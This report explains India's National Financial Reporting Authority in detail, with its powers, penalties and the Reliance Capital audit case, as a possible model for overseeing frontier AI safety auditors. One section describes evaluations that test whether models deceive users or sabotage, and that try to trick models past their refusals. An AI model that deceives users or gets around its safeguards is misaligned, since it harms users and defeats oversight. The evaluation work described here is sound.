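# India's National Financial Reporting Authority as a model for overseeing auditors of frontier AI safety

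## What do auditors do, and why would anyone regulate them?

The National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) is the Indian government body that oversees the auditors of listed and other large companies. The central government set it up on 1 October 2018, according to the NFRA's *About Authority* page. It can fine auditors for professional misconduct or bar them from audit work. The law defines in advance which breaches of duty count as professional misconduct, so the NFRA can act even if no client or investor sues.

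A newer kind of auditor checks the safety claims of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Demand for this work is growing. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to take on an outside auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The NFRA is one possible template for supervising these auditors. No published work seems to have made the comparison, so this report has to infer it from the facts on each side, using ideas that financial auditors developed long before anyone tested a language model.

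### The audit of a company's accounts

In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks the accounts a company has prepared and gives an opinion on them. *What is an audit?* (2025), an information sheet from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes this as an opinion on whether the accounts are "true and fair, or free from material misstatement".

Suppose a pump maker reports a profit of 50 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) for the year to 31 March. The auditor first decides how large an error would change an investor's mind, say 2.5 crore, and then where an error of that size is most likely. If the company is under pressure to show growth, it is probably in the sales recorded in the last days of March. The auditor can't check all 40,000 invoices, so it picks a few hundred, more from late March than from any other week, and compares each with the delivery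 note and the customer's payment. Some of the late invoices turn out to be for pumps that left the factory in April. The company moves those sales into the next year, the profit drops to 46 crore, and the auditor signs the audit report. A pension fund then buys shares and a bank lends the company money, both relying on the 46 crore figure without having seen an invoice.

Auditors have names for most of what happened there. *In depth guide to public company auditing* (2011), by the large audit firm PwC, describes checking a sample as examining the evidence "on a test basis". The 2.5 crore is the auditor's view of materiality. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who use the accounts. Even a small misstatement may be material if it is fraudulent.

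The signature gives "reasonable assurance", which means that the auditor has cut the risk of missing a material error to an acceptably low level. The FRC says that this level cannot be quantified and is a matter of professional judgement. Missing a fraud is therefore not in itself misconduct, because a careful auditor can draw an honest sample that happens not to include it. A regulator has to judge the work behind the opinion, so the auditor must have kept a record of that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, includes among its warnings from finance that people tend to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors have accepted a much more modest task.

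### Who pays, and who loses

The pump-maker chose its auditor and pays the fee, say 40 lakh (4 million) rupees. According to the FRC, the auditor still acts for the benefit of those who use the accounts and of the wider public. Suppose the managers dislike the figure of 46 crore. The auditor may lose next year's fee by insisting on it, but keeps the client by letting the 50 crore stand. If the shares later fall, the pension fund bears the loss, though it had no part in choosing the auditor.

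Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict even without regulation, but it works slowly. Companies want audits because lenders and investors trust them, and a clean opinion can make borrowing cheaper, so an audit firm known for lenient opinions should eventually lose business. Yet outsiders may learn that an audit was bad only when the company fails, which can take years, and the auditor collects its fee every year. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company, and Wirecard, the German payments company, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Two collapses cannot show how common the problem is, though, and a collapse has many causes.

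Pollution control provides better numbers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that auditors under the existing arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the researchers found that 59% were.

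That is a very large gap, and random errors would not have clustered on the lawful side of the limit. The finding comes from one state and one trade, so it does not give a rate of false opinions among chartered accountants, but it does show how inaccurate reports can be when the client pays. The researchers could measure the inaccuracy because the law sets a limit for particulates and anyone with the right instruments can retest a chimney's emissions.

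### Five jobs for a regulator

Governments have mostly stepped in after disasters. PwC called the American system "a child of crisis" in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that was studying how to hold AI companies to account. The stock market crash of 1929 led to the first audit requirements for public companies. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave those companies' managers heavier duties and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors.

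"Regulating auditors" covers five separate jobs, and a country can give them all to one body or spread them around.

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) distinguishes accounting standards from auditing standards. Accounting standards govern how a company works out its figures, such as whether the pump-maker may count a sale when it sends the invoice or only when the pumps leave the factory. Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks those figures. In the United States, a private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards and the PCAOB writes the auditing standards, with the Securities and Exchange Commission overseeing both.

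Regulators also control who may work as an auditor. Under registration, an auditor must be on the regulator's list before starting work, and the regulator may or may not test competence first. Licensing is stricter because the regulator gives permission only to those who meet set conditions and can withdraw it later.

Inspection is a routine review of an auditor's work and involves no accusation. An inspector might pull the pump-maker's file to see whether the auditor drew the sample and what happened to the odd invoices from March. Discipline begins with an allegation against a particular person or firm and can end in a fine or in debarment, which bars the offender from audit work for a stated period. Finally, an auditor who thinks a penalty is wrong should be able to appeal to a body other than the one that imposed it.

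US law empowers the PCAOB to set auditing standards and to register, inspect and discipline audit firms. The NFRA recommends standards to the central government, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors. It does not license auditors, because accountants enter the profession through the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). Section 132 of the Companies Act, as published by ICAI, sends appeals against the NFRA's penalties to a separate tribunal.

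### What an AI auditor checks

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws, let it attack each one ten times, and count how many attacks succeed. To test for a tendency, they might give the model a task that deceiving its user would help it finish, and count how often it deceives. To test a safeguard, they usually try to trick the model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse. Each test produces a number, and someone then has to decide what it means for safety.

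Running such a test is only one of the services called AI auditing. Commenters told the NTIA that AI audits take many forms and answer different questions, so anyone reading an audit needs to know what the auditor was asked to do. It helps to distinguish four kinds of work, because an auditor can fail in different ways in each.

An outside group can run a test for a developer. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies found. The outside group produces the evidence and is responsible for how it ran the test and whether it reported the result honestly, but not for tests it wasn't asked to run.

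An outsider can also review tests that the developer ran. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how people were using the models. This is the closest of the four kinds to a financial audit, in which management makes a claim and the auditor then examines it. It also shares a financial audit's weakness, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong figure from the company ends up endorsing it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and at the lower levels the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides.

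A third service is to check whether a developer follows its own published safety policy, which sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. If the policy promises a test before every major release, the auditor looks for the dated record of that test. This would be the easiest of the four services if the promises were firm. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders seldom confirmed specific claims, partly because developers had made few that were specific enough. The policies often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk, and their claims about how well the safeguards work were often vague. Several groups grade the published policies, but a good grade for the text is not evidence that the company follows it.

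The broadest audit covers the whole organisation. The auditor would ask who can overrule the safety staff, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what it does with models it uses internally but never releases. Brundage and colleagues argue that a sound test of one model can still mislead people about the company, since harm may come from a system that no outsider was shown. They call this mistake "abstraction error". They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they fully define it, did not yet exist.

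Developers and philanthropy together fund the organisations that assess AI, so the conflict over pay arises here too. Evaluators also depend on the developer for access, and one who publishes an embarrassing finding may not get an early look at the next model. So even an evaluator who takes no fee has a reason to go easy on the developer. This is not much of a worry for the pump-maker's auditor, whom the law entitles to see the books. Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay evaluators, such as through insurers, a levy on the industry or a pool of money that a regulator administers. They recommend none of these yet because evidence is scarce, and the experiment in Gujarat is one of the few studies they can cite.

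### Conduct and measurement

Conduct standards set out how auditors must act. They require an auditor to stay independent of the client, keep records and report truthfully. The rule that the pump-maker's auditor may not own shares in the company is a conduct standard. Measurement standards set out how to run a test and which results support which conclusions. Examples include the rule that a sale counts only once the pumps have left the factory, and a legal limit on particulates together with the method for sampling a chimney.

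Financial auditors have both rules of conduct and standards for the audits themselves. Many of the conduct rules could be adopted for AI with little change, and Brundage and colleagues propose a good deal of them. For example, auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between an audit job and a job in the industry. But Brundage and colleagues call the standards for AI assessments "nascent", though changing fast.

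Two evaluators might each report that a model cannot break into well-defended computers. The first claims to have run 500 trials, but its logs show only 50. The second ran all 500 and reported them faithfully, but gave the model none of the software tools that a real attacker would use, and a rival says this makes the result worthless. Any disciplinary body could punish the first evaluator for making up 450 trials, even if it knew very little about AI. To find against the second, it would need a rule about tools. If the field has not agreed on one, the body would be punishing the evaluator for taking one side of an unsettled scientific dispute.

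Some cases will be harder to classify. A duty to gather enough evidence before signing looks like a conduct standard, but what counts as "enough" depends on measurement. Financial auditors can rely on decades of practice to judge this. An AI auditor accused of doing too little could fairly ask what rule sets the minimum.

This raises the question of whether a body like India's NFRA could license AI auditors, or punish them for misconduct, while testers still disagree about how to run the tests.

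## How is the NFRA set up, and what can it do?

For almost seventy years, Indian accountants disciplined one another. Under the Chartered Accountants Act of 1949, the ICAI both admitted people to the profession and heard complaints against them. In its 2024-25 annual report, the NFRA blames self-regulation for the failure to keep accountants disciplined and accountable (NFRA, 2025). The NFRA is hardly a neutral judge, since it took over the ICAI's biggest cases, and its account includes no count of complaints or punishments. But others had reached a similar view. A parliamentary committee discussed the need for an independent audit regulator while studying the Companies Bill of 2009, and a Companies Law Committee found oversight of the profession unsatisfactory in 2016. In February 2018, the Supreme Court urged the government to consider a law like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had created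 the PCAOB.

Scandals added pressure. In January 2009 the chairman of Satyam, a large software company, confessed that about 5,000 crore rupees of cash in its accounts did not exist. An Indian firm in the PwC network had passed those accounts for years, although auditors can confirm a bank balance with the bank. Parliament provided for the NFRA in section 132 of the Companies Act 2013, but the government did not act on it for almost five years. In February 2018 the state-owned Punjab National Bank disclosed a fraud of more than 11,000 crore rupees, and the cabinet approved the creation of the NFRA about two weeks later. The government formally set up the NFRA in October 2018, on the same day that it took control of the board of IL&FS, an infrastructure lender that had begun to default on debts of roughly 90,000 crore rupees.

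The timing suggests that the bank fraud led the government to act sooner, though the law was already in place. Parliament has since amended section 132, most recently in 2019. A Bill that would change it again was still pending on 13 August 2026, according to Menon's *Parliament Session Wrap* (2026).

### The people and the money

The central government appoints all thirteen members of the NFRA: a chairperson, three full-time members and nine part-time members. Under *The National Financial Reporting Authority (Manner of Appointment…) Rules, 2018* (2018), the chairperson needs at least 25 years' experience in accountancy, auditing, finance or law, and full-time members need at least 20. No member needs to have worked as an auditor. Nitin Gupta, who became chairperson in July 2025, had earlier run India's direct tax board, according to the Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Shri Nitin Gupta assumes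 charge of Chairperson, NFRA* (2025). He still held the post in late October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Audit can't replace a lender's due diligence* (2026).

A search committee led by the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, recommends candidates for the four full-time posts. The other members are an official from the prime minister's office, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Corporate Affairs and three experts nominated by the government. The NFRA's chairperson joins the committee when it recommends full-time members. Appointees serve for three years or until they turn 65, whichever comes first, and can serve one more term. The government can remove them early only on the committee's recommendation and on one of five grounds, which include bankruptcy, incapacity and abuse of the position. Corporate Law Reporter's *Section 132 of Companies Act, 2013*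 reproduces these rules along with the amended section.

Seats on the NFRA are sometimes vacant. It had only two full-time members on 31 March 2025. Taxmann's *Govt Appoints Chairperson and Members of NFRA for Three-year Term* (2025) lists three named in a government notification that August.

The chairperson and full-time members may not be associated with any audit firm or related consultancy while in office or for two years afterwards. During those two years, they also may not work for anyone who was a party to a case before the NFRA, unless the employer is a government body or a state-owned company. They may never practise before the NFRA after leaving. The rules set no waiting period before joining, so a partner could move directly from an audit firm to the NFRA if they could sign a declaration of independence and the government accepted it.

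Part-time members face a looser test, which excludes only people whose financial or other interests are likely to prejudice their work. Four of the nine represent public bodies: the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, the national auditor, the central bank and the securities regulator. Two are outside experts, and the two serving in March 2025 had both taught accounting at business schools. The other three are the ICAI's president and the heads of its boards for accounting standards and auditing standards.

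The ICAI therefore has three of the thirteen votes when the full NFRA meets to recommend standards, but none when the NFRA inspects or disciplines auditors. An executive body of the chairperson and the full-time members does that work. Parliament added this body to the Act in an amendment that took effect on 15 August 2019, according to the notes in *Section 132. Constitution of National Financial Reporting Authority*.

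The NFRA's money also comes from the central government, and the rules forbid it to take funds, gifts or sponsorship from anyone else. NFRA's *Annual Accounts 2024-25* (2025) show a grant of 44 crore rupees, of which 15.5 crore was for salaries, and no income from fees. If the average employee cost 20 lakh rupees a year, which is only a guess, the salary grant would pay for fewer than eighty people. India has several thousand listed companies. The NFRA issued 23 disciplinary orders in 2024-25, and TaxGuru counts 12 inspections between 2019-20 and 2024-25.

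The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's state auditor, audits the NFRA's own accounts. It accepted the 2024-25 accounts as true and fair but found that the NFRA had not followed the Indian accounting standard on government grants. It had raised part of this problem a year earlier, and the NFRA had not corrected it.

This setup makes the NFRA fairly independent of accountants but much less so of ministers. The government appoints its members, funds it and, TaxGuru reports, agrees output targets with it in a memorandum. The state also owns large banks and power companies whose auditors the NFRA oversees, so a strict decision could embarrass the government. This is a weakness in the design, not evidence that anyone has interfered in a case. A levy on audit firms would make the NFRA less dependent on ministers, but it would then depend on money from the firms it disciplines.

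### Whose auditors it oversees

The NFRA's reach depends on the company and not on the size of the audit firm. A sole practitioner who audits one small listed company falls under it, while a large firm's audit of a small family business does not. Rule 3 of the Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *National Financial Reporting Authority Rules, 2018* (2018) covers the auditors of:

- companies with securities listed on any stock exchange, in India or abroad;
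- unlisted public companies with paid-up capital of at least 500 crore rupees, or annual turnover of at least 1,000 crore, or loans, debentures and deposits of at least 500 crore in total, as on 31 March of the preceding financial year;
- insurers, banks, companies that generate or supply electricity, companies governed by a special Act, and certain bodies that an Act of Parliament has created;
- any other company, body or person, or any class of them, that the central government refers to the NFRA in the public interest;
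- foreign subsidiaries and associates of any of the above, if the subsidiary's or associate's income or net worth exceeds 20% of the consolidated figure for the Indian parent.

Paid-up capital is the money that shareholders have paid in for their shares, and debentures are a form of borrowing from investors.

Suppose the pump-maker is an unlisted public company with paid-up capital of 60 crore, turnover of 700 crore and loans of 520 crore. Its capital and turnover are below the thresholds, but its loans alone bring its auditor under the NFRA. Even if it then pays off 100 crore of debt and falls below the loan threshold, the auditor stays covered for another three years.

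"Public" here is a legal category that excludes private companies, which cannot offer their shares to the public, though some are very large. A private company could pass all three thresholds without bringing its auditor under the NFRA, unless it fitted another class on the list or the government referred it. Ministers can use the power of referral to extend the list to a new class of company without going back to Parliament.

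### How it gets evidence

Auditors of covered companies file a return with the NFRA by 30 November each year. In an inspection, the NFRA can ask for their working papers, examine the audit plan, test the firm's quality controls and order improvements by a set date. It must use officers or experts with enough experience of auditing the relevant industry. It must also publish the failings it finds, unless it records in writing why publication would be against the public interest.

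A misconduct investigation can begin in three ways: the government refers a matter, the NFRA finds a possible problem through its own monitoring, or the NFRA acts on its own initiative (*suo motu*), in which case it must write down its reasons. The rules do not oblige the NFRA to open a case when an investor complains. Its cases in 2024-25 included referrals from the ministry, the securities regulator and other organisations, as well as some it took up on its own initiative.

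For an investigation, section 132 gives the NFRA four powers of a civil court. It can order people to produce accounts and other documents, summon them and question them on oath, and inspect books and registers wherever they are. It can also issue a "commission", appointing someone to examine a witness or documents on its behalf. In the pump-maker's case, it could summon the sales manager to explain the invoices from late March. It could not punish the manager for a false invoice, because its power to fine and debar covers only chartered accountants and their firms. If it has evidence that a company broke company law in a way that may involve fraud of one crore rupees or more, it must report this to the central government.

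The NFRA's listed powers do not include searching an office or seizing a computer, so it relies heavily on what the auditor hands over. The auditors of Brightcom, a digital advertising company, gave the NFRA incomplete information. The NFRA responded with a show-cause notice for non-cooperation, the formal charge that opens disciplinary proceedings, and offered several hearings. According to the NFRA's annual report, the audit firm still refused to cooperate and submitted a false affidavit to avoid producing documents or attending. The NFRA still found gross negligence, but had to do so without the complete file.

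### What the ICAI keeps

The ICAI still trains and admits accountants, and it still disciplines them over audits of companies outside the NFRA's list. The NFRA relies on the ICAI's admissions because it can discipline only members and firms registered under the 1949 Act. That Act also supplies the definition of misconduct, so the rules on who counted as an auditor and what an auditor must not do were already in place when the NFRA was created.

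The NFRA and the ICAI have power over the same auditors, so their cases could easily conflict. Section 132 therefore bars any other institute or body from starting or continuing a misconduct case once the NFRA has opened an investigation into the matter. For auditors of covered companies, the rules go further and allow only the NFRA to start a case. As a result, auditors don't have to answer the same charge twice, and the ICAI cannot clear a member whom the NFRA is still investigating. But if the NFRA overlooks a bad audit of a listed company, or lacks the staff to pursue it, the ICAI cannot start a case itself.

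The ICAI drafts new accounting and auditing standards, and changes to old ones, and sends them to the NFRA. The NFRA can ask for more information before its full membership decides what to recommend to the central government. Only the government can give a standard legal force under this procedure. In 2024-25 the NFRA recommended 40 auditing standards this way.

From its first day, the NFRA could discipline auditors under existing standards. Section 143(10) of the Companies Act gives legal force to the auditing standards written by the ICAI, the profession's own body, until the government notifies others.

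### Fines and bans

Under the Act, the fine for an individual auditor ranges from one lakh rupees (100,000) to five times the fees received, and the fine for a firm ranges from five lakh rupees to ten times the fees received. Parliament first set the firm's minimum at ten lakh but halved it before the NFRA opened.

If a firm audited the pump-maker for the fee of 40 lakh rupees, the NFRA could fine the firm between 5 lakh and 400 lakh (4 crore). If an accountant practising alone did the audit for the same fee, the maximum would be 200 lakh (2 crore). The maximum for a partner in a firm is unclear, because section 132 does not specify whether "fees received" means the firm's fee or the partner's share of it. When fees are very small, the formula can also put a firm's maximum fine below its minimum. Ten times a fee of 40,000 rupees is 4 lakh, which is less than the 5 lakh minimum.

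The maximum fine depends on the audit fee, however much harm was done. According to the NFRA's annual report, the Coffee Day group, a coffee and hospitality business, diverted 3,535 crore rupees from seven subsidiaries to a company its controlling shareholders owned. Even in such a case, the audit fee limits what the NFRA can fine the auditor. A fine of ten times the fee is also less severe for the firm than it sounds. If the pump-maker's auditor hopes to keep the client for ten more years, arguing with the managers puts 4 crore rupees of future fees at risk. If it gives in instead, the maximum fine is also 4 crore, but it pays only if the NFRA finds out.

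Debarment can cost an auditor far more than a fine. The NFRA can bar an individual or a firm for six months to ten years, in addition to a fine. It sends the order to every company where the auditor holds an appointment, including companies outside its usual list, and each must appoint a new auditor. A firm with 30 clients like the pump-maker would lose 12 crore a year in fees, and some of those clients would probably not return when the ban ended. If an auditor neither pays a fine nor appeals within thirty days, the NFRA informs all the auditor's clients, and they too must find someone else.

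Parliament first defined debarment as a ban on practising as a member of the ICAI, which raised the question of who would enforce it. In March 2018, a member of the upper house asked whether the ICAI would have to carry out the NFRA's orders and by what mechanism. According to Rajya Sabha's *Empowering ICAI to implement orders of NFRA* (2018), the minister did not describe a mechanism but said that section 132 provided "suitable clarity and flexibility". The amendment of August 2019 narrowed the ban to audits and internal audits of companies and other corporate bodies, and valuations under the Companies Act. A debarred accountant can remain a member of the ICAI and, as far as the NFRA's order is concerned, go on preparing tax returns.

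### Appeals

An auditor can appeal against a fine or a ban to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which also hears other company and insolvency cases. Parliament had planned a separate appeal body for the NFRA, with up to three members appointed by the government. It dropped that plan in an amendment that took effect in February 2018, before the NFRA had fined or banned anyone.

An auditor appealing a fine must deposit 10% of it with the tribunal, so a firm facing the full 4 crore would deposit 40 lakh. An order normally takes effect thirty days after the NFRA issues it, though the NFRA can set another date if it gives a reason. An appeal does not automatically suspend a ban, so an auditor who wants to keep working has to ask the tribunal for a stay. Winning the appeal a year later may not help a firm much if its clients have already replaced it. The ICAI has asked the government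 to provide for a stay in the new Bill, according to *ICAI pitches for 3 independent auditors on NFRA governing body* (Dey, 2026).

This right of appeal covers only penalties. Section 132 gives a firm no appeal against a critical inspection report, even though the NFRA publishes its findings and they can damage the firm. After the tribunal rules on a penalty, section 423 of the Companies Act allows a further appeal to the Supreme Court, but only on questions of law.

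## What counts as professional misconduct, and how does a case run?

The NFRA has to prove "professional or other misconduct" before it can fine or bar anyone. The Companies Act takes its definition of that phrase from section 22 of the Chartered Accountants Act 1949, which refers to lists of acts and omissions in that Act's schedules. The NFRA therefore punishes auditors under the profession's own lists, although the pending Bill would widen the definition.

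The NFRA's usual charges come from Part I of the Second Schedule. Five of them appear in its *Order in the matter of Reliance Capital Ltd. For FY 2018-19* (2024), which ended a case against the auditors of a large finance company.

### The five charges

The NFRA could prove some of these charges with little more than emails and dates, but others make no sense without a technical standard.

- Clause 5 covers an auditor who knows a material fact that the accounts wrongly leave out, and who keeps quiet about it. Suppose the pump-maker's largest customer belongs to the managing director's brother, and the auditor has an email about it. Accounting standards have rules on family dealings, but anyone can see why a lender would want to know, so the NFRA could probably prove this without much technical help.
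- Clause 6 covers an auditor who knows of a material misstatement in the accounts and fails to report it. If the bank has told the auditor that a deposit does not exist, the accounts are wrong by any standard. The late-March invoices are harder, because the profit of 50 crore is wrong only under the accounting rule on when a sale counts.
- Clause 7 covers an auditor who "does not exercise due diligence or is grossly negligent". Signing without opening the books would qualify anywhere. Checking 100 invoices where another auditor would have checked 300 might not, and the NFRA would need a standard, or at least a settled practice, to decide.
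- Clause 8 covers an auditor who gives an opinion without obtaining sufficient information. An empty file proves it. With a half-full one, the argument is about what "sufficient" means, and that takes the NFRA back to the auditing standards.
- Clause 9 covers an auditor who fails to point out a material departure from the generally accepted audit procedure. If the pump-maker won't let the auditor write to its bank, the auditor has to tell readers that this usual check did not take place. The NFRA can't prove this charge at all unless the profession has a generally accepted procedure.

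Clauses 5 and 6 depend least on technical standards, but they require proof of what the auditor knew, which is often harder to prove than what the auditor did. Clauses 7 and 8 don't require proof of knowledge, so an auditor can't avoid a finding of misconduct under them by failing to look.

### From a letter to an order

Reliance Capital had two auditors for the year to March 2019, Price Waterhouse and a Mumbai firm, Pathak H.D. & Associates. In June 2019 Price Waterhouse reported suspected fraud to the Ministry of Corporate Affairs and resigned without signing an audit report. The ministry told the NFRA about this in a letter of 29 May 2020. Pathak had meanwhile signed a report stating that nothing at the company called for a fraud report. The NFRA noticed the contradiction and decided on its own initiative to examine Pathak's work.

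Other cases begin with the securities regulator. In March 2022 it wrote to the NFRA about inadequate disclosures by an audit firm, according to the NFRA's *Order in the matter of Statutory Audit of Reliance Home Finance Limited*. *NFRA Imposes 10 Years Ban & 20 Lakhs Penalty Upon Statutory Auditor* (Balakrishnan, 2024) describes a case in which the regulator complained about the accounts of Seya Industries, a manufacturer, and about the auditor's failure to cooperate. The NFRA barred that auditor for ten years.

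Once it has a reason to look, the NFRA asks for the audit file. It wrote to Pathak on 24 November 2021, a year and a half after the ministry's letter. The firm asked for more time and uploaded the file on 7 February 2022. The NFRA read it alongside the company's annual reports and Pathak's letters, and concluded there was a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer.

The show-cause notice followed on 25 July 2023. Under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs rules of 2018, a notice must set out the alleged facts, the evidence for them, the provisions the auditor allegedly breached and the action the NFRA proposes. It must also enclose the documents the NFRA relies on.

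Pathak and two of its partners replied on 26 August and denied every charge. One partner, Parimal Kumar Jha, had led the audit and signed the report. The other, Vishal D. Shah, was the quality reviewer, whose job was to check Jha's main judgements before the firm issued the report.

The NFRA offered the auditors a hearing on 30 January 2024, and they came with a lawyer. At Jha's request, the NFRA moved the hearing to 19 February. It also granted Jha's request for the ministry's letter and a Price Waterhouse working paper mentioned in the notice, neither of which it had handed over before. The hearing continued by video on 21 February, the auditors sent written summaries on 1 March, and the NFRA issued its order on 12 April.

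The rules give an NFRA division ninety days to dispose of a notice, from the day it is assigned the notice. This case took 262 days from notice to order, and the auditors' requests at the hearing stage account for only about three weeks of that.

The NFRA must give reasons in its order. It can take no action, issue a caution, or impose a fine, a ban or both. It publishes the order and sends copies to the government and the ICAI, and in this case it also sent copies to the securities regulator and the central bank. The order came almost four years and eight months after Jha signed the audit report, too late to help any bank that had relied on the report when lending money in 2019.

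### Why the audit file matters so much

An audit file holds the plans, tests, notes and letters behind the auditor's opinion. By the time the NFRA judges the work, the file is often the only record made during the audit.

The NFRA treats work missing from the file as work not done. Jha's reply included documents about whether borrowers had confirmed their loans, but the NFRA refused to consider these documents because they were not in the file. It also rejected the auditors' claim that they had tested accounting entries for signs that managers had overridden the company's controls, because it found no trace of those tests.

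This approach stops auditors from producing the missing work after they are charged. But it is hard on auditors who did careful work but wrote little of it down, and it gives firms a reason to spend time on paperwork that they might have spent on checking.

An auditor who loses the whole file would therefore have almost no defence. Withholding papers did not protect Brightcom's auditors either. Anyone who breaches the 2018 rules also faces separate punishment under section 450 of the Companies Act. Poor records alone can lead to fines. The NFRA cites a case in which the PCAOB fined KPMG's Indian firm $1 million, and one of its partners $75,000, over lapses in documentation.

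An altered file is a harder problem. Without a power to seize computers, the NFRA would have to detect the change by comparing the file with papers that other people hold. In the Reliance Capital case, it had Price Waterhouse's letters and the minutes of the audit committee, the group of directors who deal with the auditors. When a company has only one auditor, the NFRA may have much less to compare the file with.

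### What Reliance Capital's auditors did

Reliance Capital had borrowed about 44,000 crore rupees, including 12,000 crore from banks, and it invested mainly in other companies in its group. On 24 April 2019 Price Waterhouse wrote to the company, with a copy to Pathak, about its loans to and investments in 13 of those companies, which totalled roughly 12,571 crore. Eleven of the 13 were making losses and had debts greater than their assets, and six of the 13 had no employees.

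One set of payments looked especially odd. Reliance Capital had valued its debentures in a group company at 1,333 crore. It sold them to another group company for 2,160 crore and booked a gain of 827 crore. The buyer paid 2,270 crore, including interest, in 23 instalments on 29 September 2018. On the same day, Reliance Capital lent exactly the same amount to two other group companies. Pathak later went through the bank statements and found 86 such transactions during the year, worth 5,900 crore.

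The two audit firms had not divided the work, so each was responsible for all of it. SA 299, the Indian standard on joint audits, required Pathak to agree or disagree with Price Waterhouse's concerns. The NFRA found no sign in the file that Pathak worked on these concerns for seven weeks. Price Waterhouse resigned on 11 June. The next day the audit committee asked Pathak to examine the transactions, and by 25 June Pathak had concluded that none of them called for a fraud report.

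Jha argued in his defence that Price Waterhouse had resisted Pathak's efforts to engage, had not explained its reasoning and had raised no such concerns the year before. He thought the news had swayed Price Waterhouse, and Pathak suggested that it wanted an excuse to leave. Pathak also claimed to have revised its audit strategy on 11 June, before the committee asked for anything, but its own working paper was dated 12 June and recorded that the review followed the committee's meeting. This is the strongest part of the NFRA's case, because it relies only on an auditor's duty to respond to a fellow auditor's warning and on dated documents.

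The NFRA also accused Pathak of reviewing its own work. Reliance Capital stated in a note to its accounts that no fraud report had been needed, and its directors credited Pathak with that finding. On 14 August Jha signed an audit report with an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that directs readers to something in the accounts without changing the auditor's opinion. In it he endorsed the company's note and mentioned an "in-depth examination" by legal experts. But the lawyers had considered only the letters between the company and Price Waterhouse, and Jha told the NFRA that he had not relied on the lawyers.

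The NFRA called this paragraph misleading, and it is hard to disagree. The self-review charge is more debatable. Jha replied that he would have had to examine the transactions even if the committee had not asked him to, and the NFRA itself faulted him for not doing so sooner. The NFRA answered that the directors had formed no view of their own, so Jha had supplied the conclusion for the company's accounts and then given an opinion on it.

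### Could the borrowers repay?

The largest sums depended on this question. Pathak noted that the borrowers' finances would look much better if the debentures they had issued counted as shares. The NFRA objected that Pathak had never worked out whether they did.

Jha said he had relied on letters of comfort, which are assurances of support, from two companies in the group. His own file recorded that the auditors had not relied on such a letter, because the group's finances had weakened. He said borrowers had paid only a few days late, but the file showed delays of 60 to 151 days. One borrower had confirmed a debt of 581 crore, although its whole balance sheet was 20.7 crore and did not include the debt. Reliance Capital explained that the borrower had set the loan off against money it had lent to someone else. Pathak accepted this, though the NFRA said no accounting standard allows it.

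On 2 August Pathak did challenge the company about Crest Logistics, which owed it 3,026 crore, more than any other borrower. Pathak asked for better security or an adequate provision (an amount set aside for expected losses). On 13 August the managers pointed to an agreement to acquire 1,500 crore of Crest's assets and a valuation of more than 15,000 crore. The agreement did not specify which assets would be acquired or when. Pathak did not examine the assets or their valuation, and Jha signed the audit report the next day.

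The NFRA then tried to estimate the missing provisions. Ind AS 109, the Indian accounting standard on financial instruments, sorts loans into three stages as they get worse. Reliance Capital had added its own stage "2A" for some late payers. The NFRA moved all ten loans on its list to the third stage, assumed that this stage required a provision for the full amount, and estimated a shortfall of up to 6,412 crore. That figure is the 8,936 crore outstanding minus the 2,524 crore the company had already set aside.

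That figure is a worst case. Elsewhere in the order, the NFRA explains that the standard concerns the losses a lender expects over the life of a loan, and a lender may expect to recover something even from a bad borrower. An expert could reasonably argue for a smaller number, but Jha had no good number of his own. He had noted down the company's model and checked the arithmetic without testing the assumptions, which was careless whatever the right provision was.

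### The verdict and the challenge in court

The NFRA found Pathak and Jha guilty on all five charges. It found Shah guilty on two: lack of due diligence or gross negligence, and insufficient information.

The evidence on those two charges was plentiful. The findings under clauses 5 and 6 are weaker, because those clauses cover only facts and misstatements "known to" the auditor. Jha knew the borrowers were in poor shape, since he had written it down. But the NFRA reasoned that the loans were misstated because nobody had tested whether the borrowers could repay them, and an untested figure is not necessarily one the auditor knows to be false. In its reasons for the charges under clauses 5 and 6, the NFRA did not explain how it had established what Jha knew.

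The NFRA fined Pathak 3 crore rupees, Jha 1 crore and Shah 50 lakh. It barred Jha from audits for ten years, the longest ban the law allows, and Shah for five. It did not bar Pathak, the audit firm, and did not explain why. The order omits the audit fee, so a reader cannot check the fines against the legal maximum, which depends on that fee. If the NFRA kept to the maximum, Pathak must have received at least 30 lakh for the audit.

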